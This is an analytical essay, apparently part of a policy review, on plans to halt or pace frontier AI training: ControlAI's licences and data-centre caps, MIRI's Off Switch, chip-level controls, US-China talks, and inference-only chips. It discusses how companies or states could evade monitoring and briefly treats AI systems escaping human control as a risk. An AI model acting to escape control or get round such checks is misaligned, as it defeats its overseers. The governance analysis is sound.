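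The last prohibition concerns what ControlAI calls unbounded systems. Before building or releasing a system, a developer must make a safety case, an argument that the system will not use certain dangerous capabilities. Making this case is fairly easy for AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins. Miotti thinks it is also possible in principle for general models, for instance if a developer could show that a model had learned no chemistry, but he said nobody had done it.

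The effect of this last prohibition depends on how strictly the regulator applies it. If the regulator applied it literally, no developer could make the case for a general frontier model, and frontier training would stop on the day the law took effect. If the regulator accepted weaker arguments, companies could continue training under closer supervision, and the law would work as a licensing system.

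### Three licences

| Licence | Who needs it | Threshold | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of large models | 10^25 FLOP for a run | A plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | 10^17 FLOP per second | Tracking of hardware and checks on customers' identity |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | None | Review of changes; automatic approval if capabilities do not rise significantly |

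The regulator could revoke the licences of a developer that broke a prohibition, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. In extreme cases, the full plan would let the regulator dissolve a company and auction its assets. A safety board would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down.

Monitoring a run would mostly mean examining the developer's plans before, during and after training, while the cloud provider kept track of the hardware and the customer. Providers would also need a way to shut a run down, but they might hesitate to use it because each shutdown would lose them money. A regulator that could shut runs down itself would hesitate less, and companies could sue it for needless shutdowns.

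The American version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* uses the same numbers but adapts the plan to American institutions. Congress would turn the government's existing AI institute into an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce. The president would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with the seats split almost equally between the parties. Fees from the regulated companies could fund the agency, as industry fees partly fund the Food and Drug Administration. Funding by fees suits a licensing system better than a halt, since an agency that refused every training licence would presumably lose some of its income.

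The threshold for a compute licence is the peak speed of about 100 H100s, compared with MIRI's 16. A data centre that size running continuously at full speed would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a single operator below the threshold could hardly perform a run that needed a training licence. Ten such sites working together could do it in under four months if the links between them were fast enough. Customer checks would not detect them, because only licensed operators have to carry out those checks.

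### Whether the numbers still fit

For the leading companies, 10^25 FLOP is still a useful threshold. The earlier example of a run on 100,000 H100s would use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold, so a regulator would know about every such run in advance.

DeepSeek-V3, from a company just behind the leaders, would need no training licence at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, although the 2023 draft would have banned it. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed threefold each year, a developer in October 2026 could match a 10^25 FLOP run from October 2024 with slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. To cover models as capable as those covered when ControlAI published the plan, the safety board would then have to lower the threshold to roughly the 2023 limit.

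Training FLOP also leave out the computation a model uses while answering. Many recent models improve their results by working longer on each question, and Miotti conceded that this challenges limits based on training. He proposes adding other tests. In one, regulators would give an AI system the same tasks as remote workers and treat a system that did better as having crossed the compute threshold. This would catch a model that was far more capable than expected from its training FLOP, but only after somebody had trained it.

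So a regulator could use the threshold to identify which companies to watch, but the threshold would not keep dangerous capabilities out of smaller runs. For that, the plan depends on the four prohibitions, which are much harder to check than a FLOP count.

### A cap on data centres

ControlAI would also limit the total computing power of each data centre to lengthen breakout time, which is how long a company or government that decides to cheat would need to train a forbidden model. If no site is very large, a cheater needs a known number of years, or has to smuggle in more chips and risk discovery. Miotti argued that governments could impose this limit immediately, without any new technology.

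In the interview, he described the cap as fairly high but gave no number. To stretch the 5 × 10^26 run from five months to five years, the cap would have to be about 8,000 H100-equivalents, a twelfth of those 100,000 chips. A cap of 50,000 would stretch the run to ten months. Any cap low enough to make the run take years would force the owners of the biggest sites to switch off or move most of their chips.

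Better methods shorten the breakout further. With the same threefold yearly saving in compute, a cheater limited to 8,000 chips would finish soonest by waiting about a year and a half and then training for eleven months, taking roughly two and a half years in total instead of five. Progress would probably slow down if nobody could test ideas at full scale, but the ban on AI improving AI still lets people look for better methods, whereas MIRI's draft restricts that research. This is probably the most serious objection to Phase 0, since monitoring large data centres would do little to stop people finding better methods.

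A cheater might also split one training run across many capped sites. When the interviewer gave the example of a million chips divided among a hundred data centres, Miotti replied that slow connections currently make such runs inefficient, and that sanctions and monitoring would have to deal with the remaining risk.

### The international bodies of Phase 1

One of Phase 1's two main institutions, an International AI Safety Commission modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor stocks of computing power, make sure that each member runs a licensing system and check that members enforce the safety conditions. Countries would also monitor one another. Members that broke the rules, and non-members that undermined them, would face sanctions.

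The other body, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would do research. Miotti compares it to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries run jointly. GUARD's staff would work under security as tight as that of military projects and could do more advanced work than private companies would be allowed to do. Members would share the results once GUARD had shown them to be safe.

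GUARD is meant to give countries a reason to join and an outlet for ambitions that would otherwise go into national projects. But if nobody knows how to control a very capable system, an international laboratory might lose control of it just as a company might, even if the laboratory were also barred from building superintelligence. The benefits are also uncertain for poorer members. The interviewer asked why Nigeria should count on receiving discoveries that could also serve as weapons. Miotti answered that GUARD might release the most sensitive work only to member governments, but others would still decide how much that promise was worth to Nigeria.

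He denied that the restrictions themselves are authoritarian, pointing out that nobody may build a nuclear bomb in a back garden. If powerful AI spreads widely, he argued, governments will later need far more surveillance to control it than if they had limited it early. That holds only if early limits prevent the spread, and they can no longer fully do so because some model weights are already public.

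Under international verification, national regulators still issue licences and punish violations, while the commission checks their work. Miotti named no date or technical milestone for the change. He wants the political agreement and institutions in place first, with in-person inspections if necessary and better tools added as they become ready.

For the early years he specified mostly ordinary tools: inspectors, hardware tracking, customer checks, the cap on data centres, and data centres' heavy power use and other visible traces. He said the gold standard would be a hardware-enabled mechanism on the chip that showed whether a training run had permission, whether its licence was still valid and how much compute it had used. In October 2024 such mechanisms existed only as prototypes.

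Some of the plan's other requirements depend on assumptions about what will be possible. Miotti assumes that large concentrations of chips are easy to find. The plan also requires developers to prove what a general model cannot do, and Miotti relies on a future science of intelligence to make this possible. Inspectors with good hardware tools could confirm that a licensed training run stayed within its FLOP limit but still be unable to tell whether the resulting model broke a prohibition.

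### A test against Chinese politics

A published red-teaming of Phase 0, an exercise in looking for ways to defeat it, covers what would happen if China adopted the plan. It describes four ways the treaty could fail. ControlAI co-hosted the event that produced the analysis.

The regulator might lack independence. *A Narrow Path* requires national agencies that politicians cannot easily overrule, with power over the largest companies. In China, officials and the firms they support can pressure an agency from several directions. The exercise cites the halted share sale of the payments company Ant Group in 2020 as one sign that regulators do not always act independently. In the exercise's scenario, the agency begins honestly, then overlooks an underreported training run and a doctored test, until a laboratory is close to superintelligence.

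Local officials in China might protect their own companies. Beijing appoints capable regulators, but provinces do much of the enforcement, and their leaders get promoted for growth and prestige. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors to protect industry. Enforcement improved when the central government sent its own inspection teams.

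Companies might exploit technical gaps. Internal checks at Chinese firms are often weak, and the exercise cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps used flaws in Android to collect data and interfere with rivals. A laboratory might train several models below the FLOP limit on grey-market chips and merge them. This scenario is the least convincing of the four, because merging separately trained models does not usually produce what one large run would. A laboratory seems likelier to train a single efficient model below the limit, since DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have done a lot with modest computation.

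The Chinese government itself might decide to leave the treaty. China would lose a lot by breaking it while it depends on foreign chips, but would lose less once it can make its own. The same reasoning already applies to the United States. *A Narrow Path* addresses this danger in Phase 1, after the national rules are in place, which is too late according to the exercise.

The suggested repairs are modeled on China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese agencies that answer to ministries led by the Communist Party. A treaty could require competent regulators and outside checks without requiring the regulators to be independent. The agency could send equipment and trainers to the provinces, which would also let it observe local officials without accusing them of anything. Central inspectors, or the Party committees already inside technology firms, could monitor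 the laboratories. Operators could save a model's states during training so that others could check the run later. Rewards for joining, such as advanced chips, senior roles in GUARD and a share of the profits from AI, would come at the beginning.

The nuclear comparison is the most useful part because it shows that China has accepted foreign inspectors without changing its political system. It is less reassuring about military sites, because the IAEA's civil inspections set no precedent for them. Party committees could equally help conceal a project the leadership wanted. Much of the analysis also applies outside China. American companies lobby their regulators too, and according to the exercise, the United States and its leading laboratories may be the bigger obstacle at present.

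### What ControlAI would now do alone

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (2026), Leahy and Alfour set out ControlAI's position on what a country should do before others join. They address defection, and their answer narrows what a country should do alone. They do not discuss the points about Chinese regulators and provinces.

ControlAI distinguishes superintelligence from its precursors, the chips, models and techniques that help to build it. It wants every country to ban superintelligence, even if no other country does, because a system nobody can control threatens the country that builds it. It opposes a country limiting the precursors on its own, since they also support the economy and the armed forces. For example, it calls a ban on new American data centres unilateral disarmament.

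They also think such a ban would fail to stop superintelligence, because companies would keep their existing data centres, build abroad or put the money into better methods. They cite an estimate that training a model equal to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73. Over seven years, the cost fell on average by a factor of about 2.5 a year, close to the usual estimate of three, though cheaper chips account for part of the fall.

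Rules on precursors would instead come through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined. Countries that built data centres above a certain size might then face export controls. Leahy and Alfour also suggest sanctions or tariffs against countries that automated too much of their economy or put general-purpose AI into military command, and they claim a right of self-defence against countries that pursue superintelligence.

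This is hard to combine with Phase 0 as ControlAI first presented it. The compute licence fits, because a country can license data centres without giving up its advantage. But if a country acted alone, a cap on data centre size low enough to give years of breakout time would remove much of the advantage that Leahy and Alfour want to protect. A literal ban on unbounded systems would remove more of it, because the country's frontier companies would have to stop while their rivals continued. If the cap and the ban on unbounded systems both wait for a critical mass of countries, the national stage consists mainly of licences and a ban on superintelligence, and most frontier training continues.

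The later position is closer to that of Scher and colleagues, who make verification part of the agreement from the beginning. A critical mass that left out the United States or China would leave a large part of the world's AI chips outside the rules. ControlAI's sequence still has the practical advantage that a single legislature can begin it. A country with two or three years of licensing would already have trained officials, customer records and a list of its larger data centres. It could meet something like MIRI's 120-day deadline for registering and consolidating chips far more easily than a country starting from nothing.

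But a rival government would have to trust the national regulator until international inspectors arrived, and a later legislature could repeal the law without breaking any promise to another state. Under MIRI's articles, inspectors from both countries must approve the larger permitted runs from the start, and if one country withdraws, the other can respond. However, nothing can begin until both countries sign. ControlAI's route could give the US a regulator before China had agreed to anything, though on Leahy and Alfour's reasoning that regulator should not yet impose the limits on computing that would make a halt enforceable.

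## Could the verification system be built before the halt?

ControlAI now wants limits on computing to start only once enough countries have joined. Governments could use the time before then to build the registers, inspection teams and laws that a halt would need. Several plans centre on such a period of preparation, and some follow it with a halt at an unspecified date. Most of the 2026 proposals do not call for a halt and would only give governments the means to slow or stop training if they later chose to.

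### MIRI's Off Switch

In May 2025, six months before MIRI published its draft agreement, its Technical Governance Team released a research agenda that proposed building an "Off Switch" first and halting "at some point in the future". The Off Switch would be the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping frontier AI on demand. This halt would cover the deployment of frontier systems as well as their development, whereas the November draft lets people keep using existing models. The halt would end once researchers had good reason to think that progress could resume without catastrophe, which the team thought might take decades.

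A government could accept the case for an Off Switch without wanting a halt. The team concedes that there may be no consensus on the need for a halt, but thinks nobody should object to humanity being able to stop AI development together if it chooses to. The ability to monitor and restrict AI would also help governments against terrorism and geopolitical shocks, so officials who doubt that AI could escape human control would still have reasons to fund an Off Switch. But these benefits give a government more reason to monitor its own companies than to admit a rival's inspectors. The United States could get much of the benefit against terrorism from a national system, which would do nothing to reassure China.

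The agenda compares the Off Switch with three other futures. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. Light-Touch is roughly the present situation, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to wreck a rival's AI projects. The team rated how much of each risk the four scenarios carry ("bad lock-in" is the danger that a bad state of affairs becomes permanent):

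| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The low ratings in the top row apply only after the halt. While engineers and diplomats are still building the Off Switch, companies keep training and the world remains in something like Light-Touch, which the team rates as high risk for both loss of control and misuse. The plan therefore becomes less safe the longer this period lasts, and the agenda's summary sets no length for it.

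### Controls along the chip supply chain

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the equipment such a switch would need. Its "Compute Pause Button" would temporarily stop training above a FLOP threshold by controlling chips at three points between the factory and the user. Most of the mechanisms come from Scher and Thiergart's survey. One of the authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt.

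| Intervention point | Mechanisms | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | FLOP caps, offline licensing, fixed sets of chips, model locking | Chips refuse or limit forbidden work |
| Traceability | Monitoring of key materials, a global register of chips, identity checks on customers, chain-of-custody records | Governments know who holds the chips |
| Regulatory | Export controls, limits on production | Governments decide how many chips exist and who may buy them |

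Under offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a valid digital licence, which the operator can load without an internet connection. Fixed sets are the closely linked groups of chips described earlier. Model locking ties a model to approved hardware.

Al Ramiah and colleagues say that credible mechanisms already exist, but they don't list which are ready. They say some of the ten or so are not, particularly those that require changes to the hardware. A government could therefore start with the registers, customer checks, export controls and production limits. But they also compare the three intervention points to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to fall if one is missing. By that standard, nobody could start the halt until the modified chips were in place.

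These plans take their sequence of steps from taxation. A government writes the tax code, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors check the accounts afterwards. For chips, the government would set the limits, licences and customer checks would block most violations in advance, and inspectors would then look for the remaining violations. The government would use the inspectors' findings to revise the rules. This is sensible but general, and it assumes a single authority. Tax auditors work for the government that wrote the code, while a halt would need auditors whom two rival governments both trust.

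Proposals use thresholds such as 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. The cluster threshold is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, which at that speed could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 28 hours. A cluster a tenth of that size would fall well below the cluster threshold but could still finish the run in twelve days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent. A government that registered only clusters above 10^20 operations a second would miss many that could break its own limit on training.

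An expert panel would revise the limits regularly to keep up with algorithmic progress, lowering the threshold whenever a model matched the previous best results with less computation. The panel would judge performance with a broad set of capability tests. Because such tests are still imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues ask for a substantial safety margin. Even so, the panel would learn that the limit was too high only after somebody had trained the more efficient model.

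### Pacing instead of halting

The 2026 proposals mostly ask for pacing, meaning a deliberate slowing or redirecting of frontier work. "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter from employees of the AI companies, had over 1,300 signatures by the Institute for Progress's count. It asked the US government to build the capacity to pace, through international coordination, automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Like MIRI's agenda, the letter asked for a capacity, but one for slowing AI research rather than stopping it.

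The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, answered the letter with a list of preparations, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Its staff members Fist, Khan and colleagues are openly unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. They recommend only measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated AI research never became dangerous. The measures should also interfere as little as possible with the spread of existing AI, avoid penalising the more cautious companies and countries, and create no new regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

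If pacing became necessary, governments would first set thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed one, it would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI more widely. Fist and colleagues warn that this will be impossible without preparation now.

Verification is one of seven areas for action in the Institute for Progress's full report, which calls for faster development of technology that would let governments that distrust each other make agreements about AI. Recommendation 22 is for Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Recommendation 23 is for countries with national AI institutes to develop verification skills together.

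Some of the groundwork would be domestic. Fist and colleagues point to the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. Under the bill, developers would send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. American officials would then know much more about frontier AI, but Chinese officials would learn almost nothing because the reports would be confidential.

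Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes pacing AI development rather than halting it. According to the news agency ANI, the essay set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Frontier training would continue through all three, perhaps more slowly. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but a company that takes this step is making a voluntary promise about evaluators, not accepting a binding limit on training.

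Pacing would be harder to verify than a halt in one respect, even though it demands less. The power readings and wiring checks that help to police a halt would not show whether a company had moved its resources from risky research to safety research, since chips may draw the same power in both cases. Inspectors would have to know what the research was. A government that prepared only to verify a halt would therefore lack much of what it needed to verify pacing, so people who want verification built first should decide whether it is for a halt or for pacing.

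### Starting in an emergency

Some people who work on these questions expect governments to do little until something frightens a president. One plan from September 2026 begins with an emergency White House meeting about superintelligence. Over the following days, officials would have to decide whether America could slow down without losing its lead, what the companies would agree to and what to offer China. The comparison is with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers made the main decisions over thirteen days. Ordinary treaties take far longer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect.

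After the scramble, the plan has three phases, starting with a rough interim deal with China. The two governments would verify compliance using the means available at the time, such as spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. The deal would give them time to build more reliable tools. That work could wait until then because much more money and senior staff would be available after the crisis. The plan's supporters reject the view that Washington should wait for a full set of technical measures before signing a deal.

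This changes what is worth preparing. Methods that depend on years of research, such as cryptographic proofs of what a training run did or secure chips of a new design, would come later. Inspection procedures, accounts of how many chips each country has bought, heat and satellite monitoring, and thinking about what to offer China would come first, because officials could use them within days and would trust them. Those two criteria are a good test for any preparation. Much of the traceability work in the Pause Button meets them, but FLOP caps built into chips do not.

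The plan's optimism about later resources is less secure. Its supporters count fewer than 100 people working seriously on monitoring and verification of frontier AI, and would not be surprised if a crisis multiplied that by a hundred or a thousand. Even a hundredfold increase would mean about 10,000 people. Most of the newcomers would know nothing about data centres or arms control, and would need training while the interim deal was already running. The number of experienced people at the start could well limit how fast the rest become useful, which strengthens the case for hiring inspectors now.

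### What governments have done

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method.

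A former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, applies the committee's legal standard to the accord in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. CFIUS may accept an agreement with a company only if it is effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord's signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, and they use "will" only when promising to meet regularly about standards. The former official concludes that the accord does not compel any signatory to change its behaviour.

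The accord contributes very little to a halt. It doesn't limit training, count chips or give any other government a role. Its most useful result may be that companies get used to outsiders examining their work. But if each company hires its own auditor and agrees on its own tests, a Chinese official would have no reason to accept the results, and an American official would find it hard to compare them.

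The contacts with China are more relevant. According to the South China Morning Post (2026), Beijing confirmed in May, after Trump's visit to China, that the US and China would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI. In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November and that the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident.

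Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the purpose on 10 November. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The reported remarks still left out chip registers, inspections and limits on training, the subjects that recommendation 22 would add.

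Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange due by November or whether the leaders' talks replaced it.

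The American government has also ruled out much of what the plans in this section would lead to. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already written that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios might not consider a bilateral verification deal to be global governance. But MIRI's first stage, in which both countries would issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips and research, goes further than anything they have agreed to.

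Rivalry between the US and China is meanwhile producing some of the same tools. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which gives the Chinese side, reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the summit, and that Beijing opposed the move. To comply, cloud providers presumably have to find out who is renting their machines, which is the customer check in the Pause Button. American officials will learn a good deal about where chips are and who uses them. But because Washington is gathering this information to use against China, the effort does little to build the trust that a halt needs, and it may lead Chinese buyers to hide their purchases better.

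### What waiting costs

Supporters of preparation argue that a chip register, a few hundred trained inspectors and some prototype equipment would cost very little compared with the value of the data centres that a halt would close. They say this preparation would let governments act within weeks if they wanted a halt, and would improve enforcement of export controls even if they never did. The Institute for Progress lists its recommendations on China and on the national institutes under "option value", the benefit of being able to choose later.

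Engineers can also test a verification method far more safely before a halt, while nobody's security depends on it. If a power sensor gives a false alarm in a trial, they can fix the fault, whereas a false alarm during a halt could persuade one government that the other was cheating, and the halt might collapse.

MIRI's answer is mostly about why the halt shouldn't wait. Scher and colleagues argue that chips will spread, secret sites may appear, and nobody can predict when AI will become too dangerous to continue. In its earlier agenda, MIRI also said that rivals can currently see each other's AI projects fairly well because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, and that this could change.

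The spread of chips is a reason to start the register early, but it does not by itself show that training must stop now, because a government could track every new chip from next month while companies went on training with them. Secret sites are a more serious worry. If two governments announced a halt to begin in five years, either could spend those years buying chips through front companies and building secret sites to house them. Inspectors would then have to find sites that were already running. Early registration reduces this danger only if foreign inspectors can check the register during the preparation period, and not just on the day of the halt.

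Nobody knows which training run will be the last safe one. This difficulty in predicting dangerous thresholds counts most against a plan to prepare now and stop just in time. Algorithmic progress makes the problem worse. As a rough example, suppose a dangerous ability needs 10^25 FLOP today, and better methods cut the computation threefold each year. After five years of preparation, the same ability would need 243 (3^5) times less computation, or about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. A group of 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about nine and a half months to do the run today, and 29 hours in five years. If the ability is still worth preventing then, inspectors will have to look for much smaller groups of chips than they would today.

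An immediate halt avoids this only if it also restricts research into better methods. MIRI's draft does so, but ControlAI's cap on data centres does not. Part of the harm that MIRI attributes to waiting therefore comes from unrestricted research, and a government could reduce it by restricting some research before it restricts training. That order would be politically strange, since it is far easier to explain a ban on building giant models than a ban on publishing ideas.

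If verification had to be built before the halt, data centre owners would lose no money by delaying it, whereas late verification costs them money under the switch-off rule in MIRI's draft. Companies that dislike a halt could postpone it by continuing to find faults in each tool, some of them real. Governments could correct for this by fixing a date, or by making permission for the largest new data centres depend on accepting the checks. Neither the May 2025 agenda's summary nor the 2026 pacing proposals include a penalty for delay, and without one, preparation could easily go on for as long as the companies wanted.

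There is a good case, then, for starting the preparations at once, but a much weaker one for delaying the halt until they are complete. A president who believed the danger was close would be unwise to wait because the method for re-running training logs was still a prototype. But if the danger were ten years away, spending three years on testing first might make the halt last much longer.

### Who decides that the system is ready

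Plans that build the verification system before the halt also need someone to decide when it is ready, and the history of nuclear testing suggests that engineers will not be able to do so. In early 1963, as War on the Rocks recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The United States asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that could not be checked without visits.

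The proposals for three and seven inspections were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept and how much spying by inspectors it would tolerate. Seismology couldn't settle the number, as an invented example shows. Suppose instruments recorded fifty suspicious tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors picked sites at random. Three inspections would have about a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have about a 55 per cent chance. Whether a 28 per cent chance of exposure would deter Moscow, or a 45 per cent chance of missing every test was acceptable to the US Senate, depended on what each side stood to gain or lose.

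MIRI's draft contains a similar figure. A country need not accept more than twenty challenge inspections a year, but negotiators might well change that limit to five or fifty. The threshold of 16 chips and the 120 days for finding them are based on more calculation, but governments could still reasonably disagree about the remaining risk.

Better verification technology may not end disagreement over a deal. A War on the Rocks article considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let monitors check it. To confirm that a run stayed within its limit, monitors might need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same facts would reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites serve its armed forces. Powerful AI would help monitors find violations,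 but also draw other conclusions from harmless-looking reports, including ones collected years earlier. Each improvement in detection could therefore make the inspected government more reluctant to accept monitoring. Efforts to protect its secrets would leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the deal could use to demand more proof.

Biological weapons are the discouraging precedent. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a pathogen, and an inspector who examines one may learn commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Partly for that reason, the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of verification. Missile silos were easier to verify because they are large, don't move and have no civilian use. Data centres are as hard to hide as silos, but like fermenters they have many uses. One building may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency.

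As a remedy, War on the Rocks suggests designing the monitoring so that it reports only whether the inspected country is complying, and so that the country can check what the inspectors collected and kept. Nobody has shown that this works against a determined state. Engineers could usefully test it in the years before a halt, on data centres doing ordinary work.

The declaration agreement itself could serve as that trial. Training would continue, so neither government would have to give up its AI industry, and each would get early warning of the other's largest runs. Inspectors would get to know the buildings, and officials would find out how often the instruments raised false alarms. But early warning is most useful to the country that is behind. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would gain little from telling its rival what it was training. As long as American officials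 expect this of a lead in AI, China has more to gain from such an agreement than the United States.

If both signed anyway, they would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one. In 1963 the two sides were able to sign a test ban by leaving out underground tests. A similar exception in an AI agreement, for military data centres or for runs below a certain size, would probably be the quickest way to get signatures. But an exception would matter more in a halt than in an exchange of warnings, because a single hidden run might be enough to build the system the halt is meant to prevent.

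## Could redesigned chips enforce the halt?

Inspectors can confirm that a chip is not training a frontier model, but it could still be used to train one later. Two proposals would change the chips themselves. The "hardwired pause", which researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed in an October 2026 working paper, would replace them with chips that cannot train frontier models. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would keep today's kind of chip in production but add a lock that stops it working without a current licence.

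### The steps of the hardwired pause

Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the paper, calls the plan a template that governments could adapt. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, he says that he and his co-authors studied only the case in which the United States and China each want to pause if they can confirm that the other is pausing. Under the plan, frontier training would stop for about ten years. Factories would stop making "training-capable" chips, such as those Nvidia sells to data centres, and make inference-only chips instead, so people could keep using existing models.

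Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that the old chips would have to be retired because they could otherwise fuel a renewed race. They think the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

Until the new chips arrive, the halt depends on much the same controls as the other plans. Governments would register the vast majority of the old chips and check that operators had configured them to make training difficult. Engineers are still developing these checks. For example, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests whether physical measurements of an Nvidia H200 can distinguish training from inference.

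Fithian argues that the checks can be imperfect because any violation that matters would be very large. Going well beyond GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the cheater would have to pass the whole fleet off as a profitable inference business. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

### What an inference-only chip lacks

In each training step, chips run the model forwards on some examples and measure its errors. They then work backwards through the network to calculate how each weight contributed to them, and adjust the weights. Inference needs only the forward run and doesn't change the weights. A chip designed only for inference can therefore leave out much of what the backward calculation needs, make the weights hard to overwrite, and omit the fast links that join thousands of chips into one machine.

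Training on inference chips would be inefficient but not always impossible. The backward calculation consists largely of the same kind of multiplication as the forward one, so a determined engineer could probably train something on a programmable inference chip. Holliday claims only that such chips would not be practically useful for training, even in large numbers. Whether that is true depends on how much slower training would be. If it were ten times slower on the new chips, a government could make up the difference with ten times as many of them, and the plan allows factories to keep producing them.

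A chip with one model's weights built into it is much harder to misuse. The Toronto company Taalas sells one, the HC1, which runs Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the factory fixes the weights permanently in the silicon, and a single transistor both stores four bits and does the multiplication that uses them. The chip also has a little ordinary memory for the conversation in progress. An engineer can't train a new model on it because the weights can't change.

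Building in the weights saves the time and energy that other chips spend fetching them from memory. Taalas claims its HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, 74 times the speed of an H200, at about 200 watts. Nobody had published independent tests when AI Central wrote about the chip. The comparison also exaggerates how many ordinary chips an HC1 could replace, since an H200 can serve many users at once. The saving is limited because the chip must still move the intermediate results it calculates while answering, as *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) notes about a related method that encodes weights in the routing of a chip's metal wires.

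Few companies would buy such chips now. As ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea* explains, nobody can correct or replace a built-in model without making a new chip, which is a serious handicap when models change quickly. Llama 3.1 was already more than a year old when the HC1 appeared. If frontier training stopped for ten years, this handicap would mostly disappear. Buyers would not have to worry about a better model arriving soon, and the manufacturer could spread the cost of the design over years of sales.

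Model size is still a problem. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights and is already close to the largest chip that a factory can normally print. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so at the same density it would need about 84 such chips working together. Inference on large models already uses groups of that size, so this is feasible, but Taalas has not yet shown it with the HC1.

ETN reports that nobody can fine-tune a built-in model, but according to AI Central, the HC1's ordinary memory can hold adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how the model behaves. Somebody could train an adapter on a few hidden older chips and load it into thousands of approved ones. Regulators could prevent this by requiring chips that either have no adapter memory or accept only officially signed adapters.

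### How long the old chips would stay

The op-ed doesn't say what the change would cost, or when production would ramp up and old chips would be retired. Other estimates suggest that the change would be slow. Scher and Thiergart allow two years or more for development, and mass production could begin only after that. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), new AI chips take even longer to displace older ones than to design and make.

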